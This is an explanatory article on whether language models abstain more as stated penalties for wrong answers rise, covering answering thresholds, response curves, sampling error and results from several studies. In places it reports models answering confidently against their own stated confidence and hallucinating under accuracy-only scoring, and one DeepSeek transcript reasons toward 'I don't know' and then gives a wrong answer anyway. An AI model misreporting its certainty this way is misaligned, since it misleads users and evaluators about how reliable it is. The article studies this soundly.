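# Whether language models abstain more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rises

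## Stated penalties and the response curve they call for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer questions with plausible but false text, which researchers call a hallucination. A model can also abstain by replying "I don't know" or something similar. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, so a model that abstains on 30% of a test has a coverage of 70%.

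How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Inventing the weight limit of a lift might do far more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. A prompt can express this as a penalty, such as three points lost for each wrong answer, or as an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% sure. If a model has a graded estimate of its own chance of being right and acts on it, a heavier penalty should lead it to abstain on more questions, or at least no fewer. Plotting the abstention rate against the stated penalty gives a response curve, whose shape is some evidence about whether the model has such an estimate and uses it.

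Most tests of language models don't penalise errors. They report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so an abstention scores zero, the same as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. GPT-5-mini has the lower accuracy, but it would score higher than o4-mini if each wrong answer lost even a tenth of a point.

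The same researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that the models should therefore guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate dropped to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. So a line in the prompt can change abstention a lot. But this line was close to an order to guess, which a model can follow without estimating its own confidence. Intermediate settings are more informative because the right choice differs from question to question.

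A line of this kind is a stated scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues call a question that carries one an open rubric. The idea comes from exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the journal article, lists national exams that deduct points for wrong answers or used to, among them India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Those exams print the penalty in the instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth it. Earlier research on hallucination also penalised errors, but mostly at the scoring stage, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues name one exception, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues whose "risk-informing" prompts contained explicit penalties. To this earlier work, Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to write the threshold into the instructions of mainstream benchmarks.

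### Why use choices instead of asking

Asking a model for a percentage is a more direct way to find out how sure it is. This percentage is called its verbal confidence. Researchers usually check whether it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence are right. But a well-calibrated model can still behave terribly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could hallucinate on every question and still have a calibration error of zero if it attached 0% confidence to each wrong answer. A model that is always right can also be poorly calibrated, if it always reports 0% confidence.

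Choices under known stakes get at something else, namely whether the estimate does any work in deciding what to reply. Kalai and colleagues call the desired pattern behavioural calibration. A behaviourally calibrated model need not output a probability. It has to give its most useful reply among those in which it is at least as confident as the threshold requires, and an auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. (Their sentence defining the ideal has the inequality backwards: as printed, the model should say "I don't know" when its chance of being correct is *greater* than the target. The surrounding text makes clear that they mean lower.)

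A single threshold reveals very little about a model's confidence on each question. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a paper on classifiers that may decline to classify, gives an example in which declining carries a penalty of 0.2 and an error carries a penalty of 1. The classifier should then answer whenever its probability of being correct exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so an observer who sees only the decision learns only which side of 0.8 the probability fell on. A graded estimate requires several thresholds on the same question. A model that answers at a 75% threshold and declines at 90% has behaved as though its confidence lay between the two, and adding a threshold at 80% would narrow that range.

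### The answering rule

Let p be the probability that the answer a model would give is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Answering brings in 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores exactly 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Multiplying out gives p + Lp > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

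p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t, so L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points, 90% to 9 and 99% to 99. Because the penalty rises so steeply at high thresholds, a graph plotted against L uses nearly all of its horizontal space for the range between 90% and 99%, while a graph plotted against t gives that range very little.

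The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gets one of these conversions wrong. It lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, but its own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3 for the 75% threshold, and the 2026 article uses 3. This looks like a slip, but a prompt that copied the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 would contradict itself. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence, so a model that is 70% sure should answer under the penalty but abstain under the stated threshold.

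The 2026 article mostly uses a different wording that calls for the same choices. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. Answering is worth p on average and abstaining is worth t, so the model should answer when p > t. Kalai and colleagues chose this wording because the rule is simple. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should guess when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Since the conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, it can't change which choice is best on any question. A language model might still treat the two wordings differently. Kalai and colleagues ran only a small check of the penalty wording, which suggested similar performance.

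Both wordings are cases of one formula. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns r, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, p, satisfies p > (r + b)/(a + b). A ranking of the three outcomes is not enough to determine this threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so a model that abstains half the time and one that hardly ever abstains could both be consistent with it. When wrong answers carry no penalty (t = 0), abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

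None of this mathematics is new. Chow (1957), working on machines that read characters, assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. The usual citation is Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit it with the cost-based model and its optimal rule, which is to choose the best available label but abstain if the expected loss from using it exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015), a physics paper about discarding measurement results, states the rule clearly for a loss of 1 for an error and λ for a rejection. The most probable hypothesis given the data is reported if its probability is at least 1 − λ, and otherwise the decision is to reject. Here λ is the cost of *abstaining*, so it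 falls as the threshold rises (λ = 0.25 matches t = 0.75 and L = 3). Some papers on language models instead use λ for the error penalty, so a larger λ means a higher threshold.

An engineer sets the penalty for errors in a character reader by adjusting the machine. With a language model, one can instead write the penalty into the question. The model then has to read the penalty, convert it into a threshold if the prompt doesn't supply one, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A failure at any of these steps could distort the response curve.

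### Coverage follows the distribution of confidence

Suppose a model follows the rule exactly and its confidence in each answer doesn't change with the stated penalty. Its coverage at threshold t is then the share of questions on which its confidence exceeds t. Raising the threshold can remove questions from that set but can't add any, so the abstention rate, which is one minus coverage, never falls as the penalty rises. The response curve is therefore monotone, though it may have flat stretches. The ideal curve, plotted against t, is the cumulative distribution of the model's confidence, so its height at 0.75 is the share of questions on which the model is at most 75% sure.

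Suppose a model has well-calibrated confidence of 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.78, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 on ten questions. At t = 0 it should answer all ten. At t = 0.5 it should skip the last three and answer seven. At t = 0.75 it should also skip the questions at 0.65 and 0.60, leaving five, and at t = 0.9 it should answer only the first two.

| Threshold t | Error penalty L | Questions answered | Expected total, following the rule | Expected total, answering all ten |
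|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +6.55 | +6.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | +4.20 | +3.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | +2.40 | −3.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | +0.90 | −24.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0 | −335.00 |

In the row for 0.75, L = 3, so the expected score of an answer is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. The five questions above the threshold contribute 0.88, 0.68, 0.52, 0.20 and 0.12, which add up to 2.40. The five below it would contribute −0.40, −0.60, −1.20, −1.80 and −2.20, a loss of 6.20, so a model that answers everything has an expected score of −3.80 instead of 2.40. Most of that loss comes from the questions the model knows least about, and the two near misses at 0.65 and 0.60 account for only one point of it.

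Declining every question scores 0 at every penalty, which makes always abstaining a natural baseline. A model with accurate confidence that follows the rule scores at least 0 on average, because it answers only when the expected value is positive. Although the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, they scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better to decline every question. This hints that a model can abstain more as the penalty rises and still decide poorly when to answer.

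The baseline also gets harder to beat as the penalty grows. At t = 0.99, the example model can at best match it. In the limiting case Combes and Ferrie describe, where rejecting carries no penalty, rejecting everything is among the optimal strategies. At very high penalties, near-total abstention is therefore weak evidence of how well a model chooses which questions to answer.

The size of the gain over the baseline depends on the scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of open models that uses the wording of Kalai and colleagues, gives a formula for the abstention-reward scale. The average gain per question equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on the answered questions minus t. In the example at t = 0.75, coverage is 0.5 and expected accuracy on the five answered questions is 0.87, so the gain is 0.5 × (0.87 − 0.75) = 0.06 per question, or 0.6 over ten. On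 the penalty scale, the same gain over ten questions is 2.4. At t = 0.9, the ten-question gains are 0.09 on the reward scale and 0.90 on the penalty scale. Decisions at strict settings might therefore seem unimportant to a reader who sees only the reward scale and important to one who sees only the penalty scale.

Experiments could make more use of a further prediction. If a model's confidence is calibrated, the questions it answers at one threshold but declines at a higher one should be ones it would get right at a rate between the two thresholds if it had to answer. The example model answers two questions at 0.5 that it declines at 0.75, and it is 60% and 65% sure of them. In a 1970 paper, Chow derived a general relation of this sort between rejection rates and error rates. If a model would have got 95% of the questions it gives up between 0.5 and 0.75 right, either its confidence is off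 or it declined them for some reason other than low confidence.

### Flat stretches, steps and hidden reversals

A flat response curve sometimes means that a model ignores the stated penalty, but a model that follows the rule perfectly can also produce one. The ideal curve depends entirely on the model's confidences, and it moves only when the threshold passes some of them. If the ten questions were five easy ones at 0.98 and five obscure ones at 0.10, a model following the rule perfectly would answer five questions at each of the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and none at 0.99. Its curve would be flat and then change suddenly. A model with the same confidence on every question, say 0.85, would answer all ten at 0.75 and none at 0.9. Judged by coverage alone, this would look like a sudden collapse into refusal, even though it is exactly what the rule prescribes.

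Test sets that are very easy or very hard for a model have a similar effect. If the model is at least 95% sure of every answer, its abstention rate is 0% at every threshold up to 0.95. If it is never more than 40% sure, the rate is already 100% at 0.5 and cannot rise further. Moon raises this second possibility for some open models that declined nearly every question at every threshold, since a model that is less than 50% sure of almost every answer would behave this way.

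The number of options in a multiple-choice question sets a minimum confidence threshold for abstaining. Combes and Ferrie note that with two possibilities, abstaining stops being useful once its penalty reaches half the penalty for an error, because a coin toss does at least as well. By the same reasoning, someone choosing among four options must give at least one of them a probability of 25% or more, so a threshold below 25% should produce no abstentions.

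Accuracy on the answered questions helps distinguish a flat curve that fits the stated thresholds from one produced by a model that ignores them. Suppose a model with the original ten confidences answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever the prompt says. It answers seven questions at every setting, with an expected accuracy of 80%. That is above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but below the threshold of 0.9, where it loses an expected 7 points in total. The model with five easy and five obscure questions has an equally flat curve, but its accuracy is 98%, and it gains an expected 4 points in total at the 0.9 threshold. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold, however, because the model might apply it faithfully to confidence that is much too high. Moon makes the corresponding point about flat curves near total abstention, which break the rule only relative to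 well-calibrated estimates, and the model's own estimates may be different.

Averages can also hide errors in which questions a model answers. Suppose that the example model answers the usual five questions at 0.75 and the correct number, two, at 0.9, but those two are the ones with confidence 0.97 and 0.65. Coverage is still 10, 7, 5, 2, yet the model has declined the 0.65 question at the lenient setting and answered it at the strict one. No fixed level of confidence can explain this item-level reversal, which lowers the expected total at 0.9 from +0.90 to −1.80.

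If a model's confidence on a question is fixed, it should switch from answering to declining at most once as the threshold rises, and never switch back. With four thresholds, only 5 of the 16 possible sequences of decisions meet this condition. With five, only 6 of 32 do, so testing more thresholds makes the check harder to pass by luck. Franc and colleagues note that either choice is optimal when the expected loss from answering equals the cost of abstaining. But a fixed confidence can equal at most one of the tested thresholds, and a free choice there can't create a reversal. Moon followed each question across five thresholds and found reversals, in large numbers on some models.

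The two conditions, on coverage and on individual questions, come from Moon's definition of a threshold-compliant policy, one that answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds t. Moon calls them necessary but not sufficient, and a model can meet both without using its confidence at all. For example, it could put the ten questions in an arbitrary fixed order, such as by length, and answer the first ten, seven, five and two of them as the threshold rises. Its coverage curve would be perfect, and it would never answer a question it had declined at a lower threshold. But if length is unrelated to confidence, the five questions it answers at t = 0.75 are no better than average, so its expected total is −1.90, half the −3.80 expected from answering all ten.

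A model can also abstain more as the stated threshold rises while using the wrong threshold itself. If it always applies half the stated threshold, it will answer too often throughout. It answers eight of the ten questions at a stated threshold of 0.75, for an expected total of +0.20 instead of +2.40.

Overconfidence produces a third case, though it is debatable whether this counts as failing to follow the rule. If the model's confidence is 20 percentage points too high on every question and it applies the threshold correctly to that confidence, the curve runs 10, 7, 5, 2, with no reversals. The five answers at t = 0.75 still have an expected total of −1.60. By Moon's definition this model complies, because it has graded confidence and uses it, even though that confidence is inaccurate. A sorted curve with a score below zero is consistent with all three cases, so telling them apart requires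 another measurement.

Whether the conditions are necessary also depends on the assumption that beliefs are fixed. "Belief" here means only the probability that governs the decision. The stated penalty is part of the text the model conditions on, so it could change that probability. A model that writes out its reasoning might check its work more carefully when the prompt threatens to take off nine points, find the right answer, and justifiably go from 60% to 95% confidence. Coverage could then rise with the penalty without the model making any mistake. The model's answer may also change between prompts, so that the two decisions concern different answers. Moon concedes that the experiment can't exclude shifts in belief and that noise in the decisions could add reversals. A reversal is strong evidence against threshold-following with fixed beliefs, but weaker evidence against threshold-following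 in general.

### Sampling error

Published curves are based on a few hundred to a few thousand questions, so small fluctuations in them mean little. If a model abstains on 20% of 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 16.5% to 23.5%. With all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the standard error would be 0.6 points. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of 500 questions, has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so an apparent fall in abstention from 20% to 18% between two thresholds is less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

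Measurement error is especially likely to make a flat curve appear to dip. If a model's true abstention rate is the same at five thresholds and each measurement has independent error, the five measured rates will come out in rising order only about once in 120 tries. A test that fails a model for any dip would therefore fail nearly every model with a flat curve, including those for which a flat curve is correct.

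Most experiments put the same questions to the model at each threshold, so the standard error of a change in abstention depends on how many questions switch in each direction. Suppose abstention falls from 20% to 18% on the same 500 questions, a net change of ten. If ten questions went from declined to answered and none went the other way, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the fall is hard to attribute to chance. If 60 went from declined to answered and 50 went the other way, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the net fall is indistinguishable from zero. In the second case, though, the average is the wrong measure, because 60 of the 110 decisions that changed did so in the direction that fixed beliefs rule out.

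A model that follows the rule with fixed beliefs has a monotone curve on *any* set of questions. An unlucky draw of questions therefore can't explain a reversal when the questions stay the same, though it can affect whether the result carries over to other questions. Such a reversal must have another cause, such as randomness in generating the text, a shift in beliefs, a grading mistake, or a real departure from the rule. Running the same threshold twice and counting how many decisions flip would show how much randomness contributes. Moon used greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next word fragment. This removes the deliberate randomness from the replies, though a changed number in the prompt could still tip a close decision.

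Moon calculated the intervals by recomputing each result on 2,000 random resamples of the questions, using the same resamples for every model and condition to keep the comparisons paired. Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test to compare each model with and without a consistency check on its answers. The test randomly swaps the two scores within questions, which they did 200,000 times, and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. The same test would also work for comparing neighbouring thresholds.

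Neither method corrects for errors in deciding what counts as an abstention. Replies such as "I'm not certain, but possibly 1912" are borderline, and in most of these experiments another language model classifies them. Moon checked 240 replies and found that the main grading model agreed with the human-adjudicated labels on 97.1%. That agreement is good, but the remaining 3% or so is larger than the 1.8-point standard error on 500 questions. If borderline replies are more common at some thresholds than at others, the disputed ones could change the shape of the curve on their own.

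## Experiments that state the penalty in points

A simple way to measure how abstention responds to the penalty is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, vary the number of points a wrong answer loses, and count the abstentions. Four studies did this, and their results seem to conflict at first. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, raised the penalty to 100 points and saw almost no abstention on two of their three tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that abstention barely changed over a similar range of penalties. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to a hundredfold rise in the penalty but abstained much more often when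 the prompt offered a large reward for abstaining.

### Prompts and penalties

Wu and colleagues used four-option questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 subjects across the humanities and sciences) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Their prompt lists the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and tells the model to score as high as possible. The model can reply with A, B, C or D, or with N to refuse.

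A refusal always earns 0. At the two strict settings, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8 or 4, so the threshold is 89% or 80%. At the two lenient settings, a correct answer earns 4 or 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the threshold is 20% or 11%. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct, which is above both lenient thresholds, so a model should never refuse at those settings.

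Mohamadi and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions in MedQA and GPQA. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, they told the model it could give "I don't know" in place of an answer. They then stated the points in the prompt and asked for an answer that maximised the expected reward. A control prompt kept the "I don't know" option but left out the points.

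Wang and colleagues call their set-up RiskEval. Its basic prompt mentions abstention only in the scoring line, which gives 0 points for "ABSTAIN". The next sentence of the prompt asks for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The prompt never states the confidence threshold for abstaining, so the model must infer it from the penalty. One of the three tests is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions on which most of the models got more than half wrong.

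I-CALM is a prompting method that combines a request for a confidence score, stated points for each outcome, and a short list of principles about truthfulness and humility. Its main test is PopQA, which asks for short factual answers, many of them obscure. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers also obtained its best guess to check whether it would have been right.

| Study | Questions | Models | How a model abstains | Points lost for a wrong answer |
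|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MedQA (1,273), MMLU (1,531), GPQA (448) | 6 | Letter N | 8 or 4 (correct earns 1); 1 (correct earns 4 or 8); two extreme settings |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | GSM8K (1,319), MedQA (1,273), GPQA (448) | 11 | "I don't know", as option E or in the answer slot | 1, 5, 25, 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | HLE (128), GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (128) | 10 | The word ABSTAIN | 0.1 to 100 |
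| Zong and colleagues | PopQA (14,267) | GPT-5 mini in the payoff comparison | "I don't know" | 1 or 100, with 0.4 or 40 points for abstaining |

### Small movements and flat lines

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash from Google. They ran each model with the scoring rule and with a plain prompt that mentioned neither points nor refusal. At the strict settings, the scoring rule raised the score in 34 of 36 comparisons, but the gains were small. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, the average rose from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question, while refusing every question would have scored 0. At the lenient settings, the average score fell slightly on all three datasets, and the models still refused some questions even though a random guess would have scored above 0 on average.

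Wu and colleagues plot the refusal rates for each setting but don't tabulate them, so the rates can only be estimated roughly from the scores. This estimate assumes that the scoring rule changed which questions the models declined but not their answers. With a penalty of 8, declining a question that the model would have got wrong saves 8 points. A gain of 0.19 points per question therefore corresponds to declining about 2% of the GPQA questions if the models would have got every declined question wrong, or about 5% if they declined at random. With the plain prompt, the same models got about half of the GPQA questions wrong.

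The wording of the prompt mattered too. Wu and colleagues worded each prompt three ways without changing its meaning. At a penalty of 8 on GPQA, stating the scoring rule raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 0.73 points per question with one wording and 0.15 with another. Because paraphrases can differ this much, it is unwise to read much into small differences in results between penalties.

Wu and colleagues also tested a setting in which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. Answering is not a mistake when a model is certain it is right, but it would be strange for these models to be certain about most of GPQA. They could work out when to refuse, since they did so nearly every time when the question was a blind guess among four boxes.

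Mohamadi and colleagues tested much higher penalties on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner, and open models from Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On MedQA, no model abstained in any of the 70,015 replies, which covered every penalty setting and the control.

An exact zero over that many replies is surprising. A grading script that failed to recognise option E would also produce it, though GPQA offered the same option and did record abstentions, which counts against that explanation. Assuming the zero is right, the models paid heavily for it. Their error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%. A model that is wrong 6% of the time and never abstains scores 0.94 − 0.06 × 25, or −0.56 points per question, at a penalty of 25. (The paper also claims that every model falls below zero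 at a penalty of 5. That can't be right for a model with 6% errors and no abstentions, which would score +0.64.)

On GPQA, by contrast, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat abstained more when the prompt stated a penalty of 100 than in the control. GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.91% of questions to 20.76% (22 questions to 93), and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.56% to 10.94% (7 to 49). These increases are several times larger than sampling error would explain. The conclusion in Mohamadi and colleagues' abstract, that prompts cannot override the effects of training, is therefore too strong.

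The increases in abstention still fall far short of what the answering rule requires. At a penalty of 100, GPT-4o answered 355 of the 448 questions, and it could get at most three wrong and still beat the always-abstain baseline. None of the 11 models got more than about three quarters of GPQA right, so GPT-4o would have needed to be extraordinarily good at picking which questions to skip.

Two transcripts from GSM8K suggest what can go wrong between noticing a risk and acting on it. In one, with a penalty of 5, a DeepSeek model called a salary problem ambiguous, reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and wrote it in the required format. It then considered what it would answer if forced to choose, and gave a wrong number as its final answer. In the other, with a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-Reasoner declined a problem about counting kittens on the grounds that the wording might be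 ambiguous, although the arithmetic was easy. A stated penalty might therefore make a model search for reasons to doubt the question rather than consult an estimate of its own ability. Two examples can't show how common either pattern is.

### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer and checked whether the decision to answer or abstain matched it, to find out whether high confidence alone explained their flat curves. They tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, two Gemini Flash models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3n, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning, and a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

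Their first measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model does what the answering rule prescribes for its stated confidence. At a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 91%, a model that reports 80% confidence and answers anyway is inconsistent. Normalised regret measures how bad the inconsistency is. It is zero if the decision follows the rule. Otherwise it is the distance between the stated confidence c and the threshold:

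normalised regret = |c − t| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 if it doesn't.

In the example, the normalised regret is 0.91 − 0.80 = 0.11. Multiplying it by 1 + L gives the expected loss in points, 11 × 0.109 = 1.2. This agrees with the expected score from answering, 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2.

Wang and colleagues report that abstention barely changed with the penalty on all three tests and that the models kept answering almost everything, even at penalties where they should have declined most questions. The table gives the HLE results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + L so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate the average. On this scale, −0.5 means a loss of 5.5 points per question at a penalty of 10 and 50.5 points at a penalty of 100.

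| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
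| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The abstention rates appear only as plotted curves, but the scores give upper limits for some of them. Dividing the score by 1 + L gives coverage/(1 + L) minus the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 mini's score of −0.853 therefore means that it answered at least 85% of the questions wrongly and abstained on at most 15% on average, at penalties where a well-calibrated model with its accuracy would have abstained on nearly all of them. The upper limits for Gemma 3n and Llama 4 Maverick are 14% and 16%.

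Overconfidence improves both policy consistency and regret, so both need to be interpreted with care. The Qwen model has the lowest regret in the table and the second-highest consistency, but its score of −0.790 is among the worse ones. Because it reports 93.5% confidence on average, it appears to be nearly following the rule when it answers. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and always answered would have perfect consistency and no regret, but would do terribly on HLE. GPT-5 nano has the highest regret partly because it reports being unsure about half the time. These measures can show that a model's decision contradicts its stated confidence, but not which of the two is wrong.

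Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply from 10 onwards on HLE and GPQA. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a simpler explanation is that the models may answer everything regardless of the penalty. The confidence needed to justify answering rises from 83% at a penalty of 5 to 91% at a penalty of 10, and many stated confidences lie between 80% and 95%. A model that always answers would agree with this threshold rule until the threshold passed most of its stated confidences, and its consistency would then drop sharply without any change in its behaviour.

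Wang and colleagues used a second prompt to test whether the models had misunderstood what the confidence score was for. It told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident enough. The curves for abstention, regret and consistency were nearly identical to those from the basic prompt. Stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose, so growing confidence doesn't explain a flat abstention curve, at least as far as stated confidence shows how sure the models were.

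### Applying the rule afterwards

Since the models didn't apply the answering rule themselves, Wang and colleagues applied it for them. They kept each answer if its stated confidence reached the threshold and counted it as an abstention otherwise. On HLE at penalties of 10 and above, this raised all ten scores by 0.313 to 0.685. GPT-5 nano gained the most, ending with a score of −0.004.

Despite these large gains, all ten models still score below 0, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 nano probably came so close to 0 because it rarely states a confidence above 91%, so the rule discards nearly all of its answers. Most of the improvement on HLE could therefore come from abstaining more, and little of it from choosing the right questions to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored −0.462 under the rule, so it must have stated very high confidence for many wrong answers.

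GPQA Diamond, whose questions are easier, gives a better test of the confidence scores. At the same penalties, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007 and GPT-5 mini's from −0.181 to 0.007. These positive scores are tiny, but even a perfect set of answers would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100. The results are some evidence that stated confidence can pick out a few answers worth giving, though only three of the ten models clearly beat the always-abstain baseline this way.

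On GSM8K, the rule made GPT-5 nano slightly worse at high penalties, from 0.005 to 0.002. The model reported an average confidence of 81% on these problems but got about 97% of them right. An answer with a 97% chance of being correct is worth giving at any penalty up to about 32. Judged by its stated confidence, the model broke the rule on nearly every question, and it did better than it would have by following the rule.

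Wang and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may not be the probability that governs its decision to answer or abstain, and that its internal probability might fit its behaviour better. GPT-5 nano's results on GSM8K are consistent with this, but they would also fit a model that always answers and is given an easy test.

The caveat is only a weak defense of the results on HLE. To justify answering almost every question at a penalty of 100, a model would need an internal confidence above 99% on almost every question, yet every model in the table got more than half of the questions wrong. If the models do have such confidence, it is so inaccurate that acting on it would be no more useful than ignoring the penalty.

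### Paying for abstention

The first three studies gave 0 points for abstaining, but Zong and colleagues also varied this score. In their standard scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, changing one value at a time.

| Points: correct / wrong / abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong | Would-be errors declined | Would-be correct answers given |
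|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | None is enough | 43% | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

The coverage figures can be calculated from the three rates to their right, to within rounding. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left coverage at about 69%, although the confidence needed to answer rose from 70% to 99.4%. Raising the abstention reward from 0.4 to 40 cut coverage by about 26 percentage points. Multiplying the reward for a correct answer by 100 increased coverage by about 6 points. This is the right direction, but the model should have answered almost everything at a confidence threshold of 1.4%.

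The reward for abstaining clearly affected GPT-5 mini more than the penalty did, but the comparison isn't quite even. When "I don't know" earns 40 points and a correct answer earns only 1, abstaining scores higher even when the model is certain of its answer, but with a penalty of 100, answering can still be the better choice on the rare question where the model is more than 99.4% sure. A fairer test would compare rewards and penalties that set the same confidence threshold for answering.

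Even so, GPT-5 mini did badly at a penalty of 100. It averaged about −29 points per question, when declining every question would have earned 0.4. It would have got fewer than half of the PopQA questions right if forced to answer them all, and 42.5% of the answers it did give were wrong. When declining earned 40 points, the model still answered 43% of the questions, so it averaged about 23 points per question out of a possible 40. No level of confidence could justify answering at that reward, unlike in the extreme setting that Wu and colleagues tried.

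Zong and colleagues also compared penalties of 0 and 1 at several smaller abstention rewards, and at each reward GPT-5 mini abstained more when the penalty was 1. Since its abstention rate was about the same at penalties of 1 and 100, this suggests that the model responds to whether errors are penalized but only weakly to the size of the penalty. The data are not enough to establish this, because they cover one model on one dataset and include no penalties between 1 and 100.

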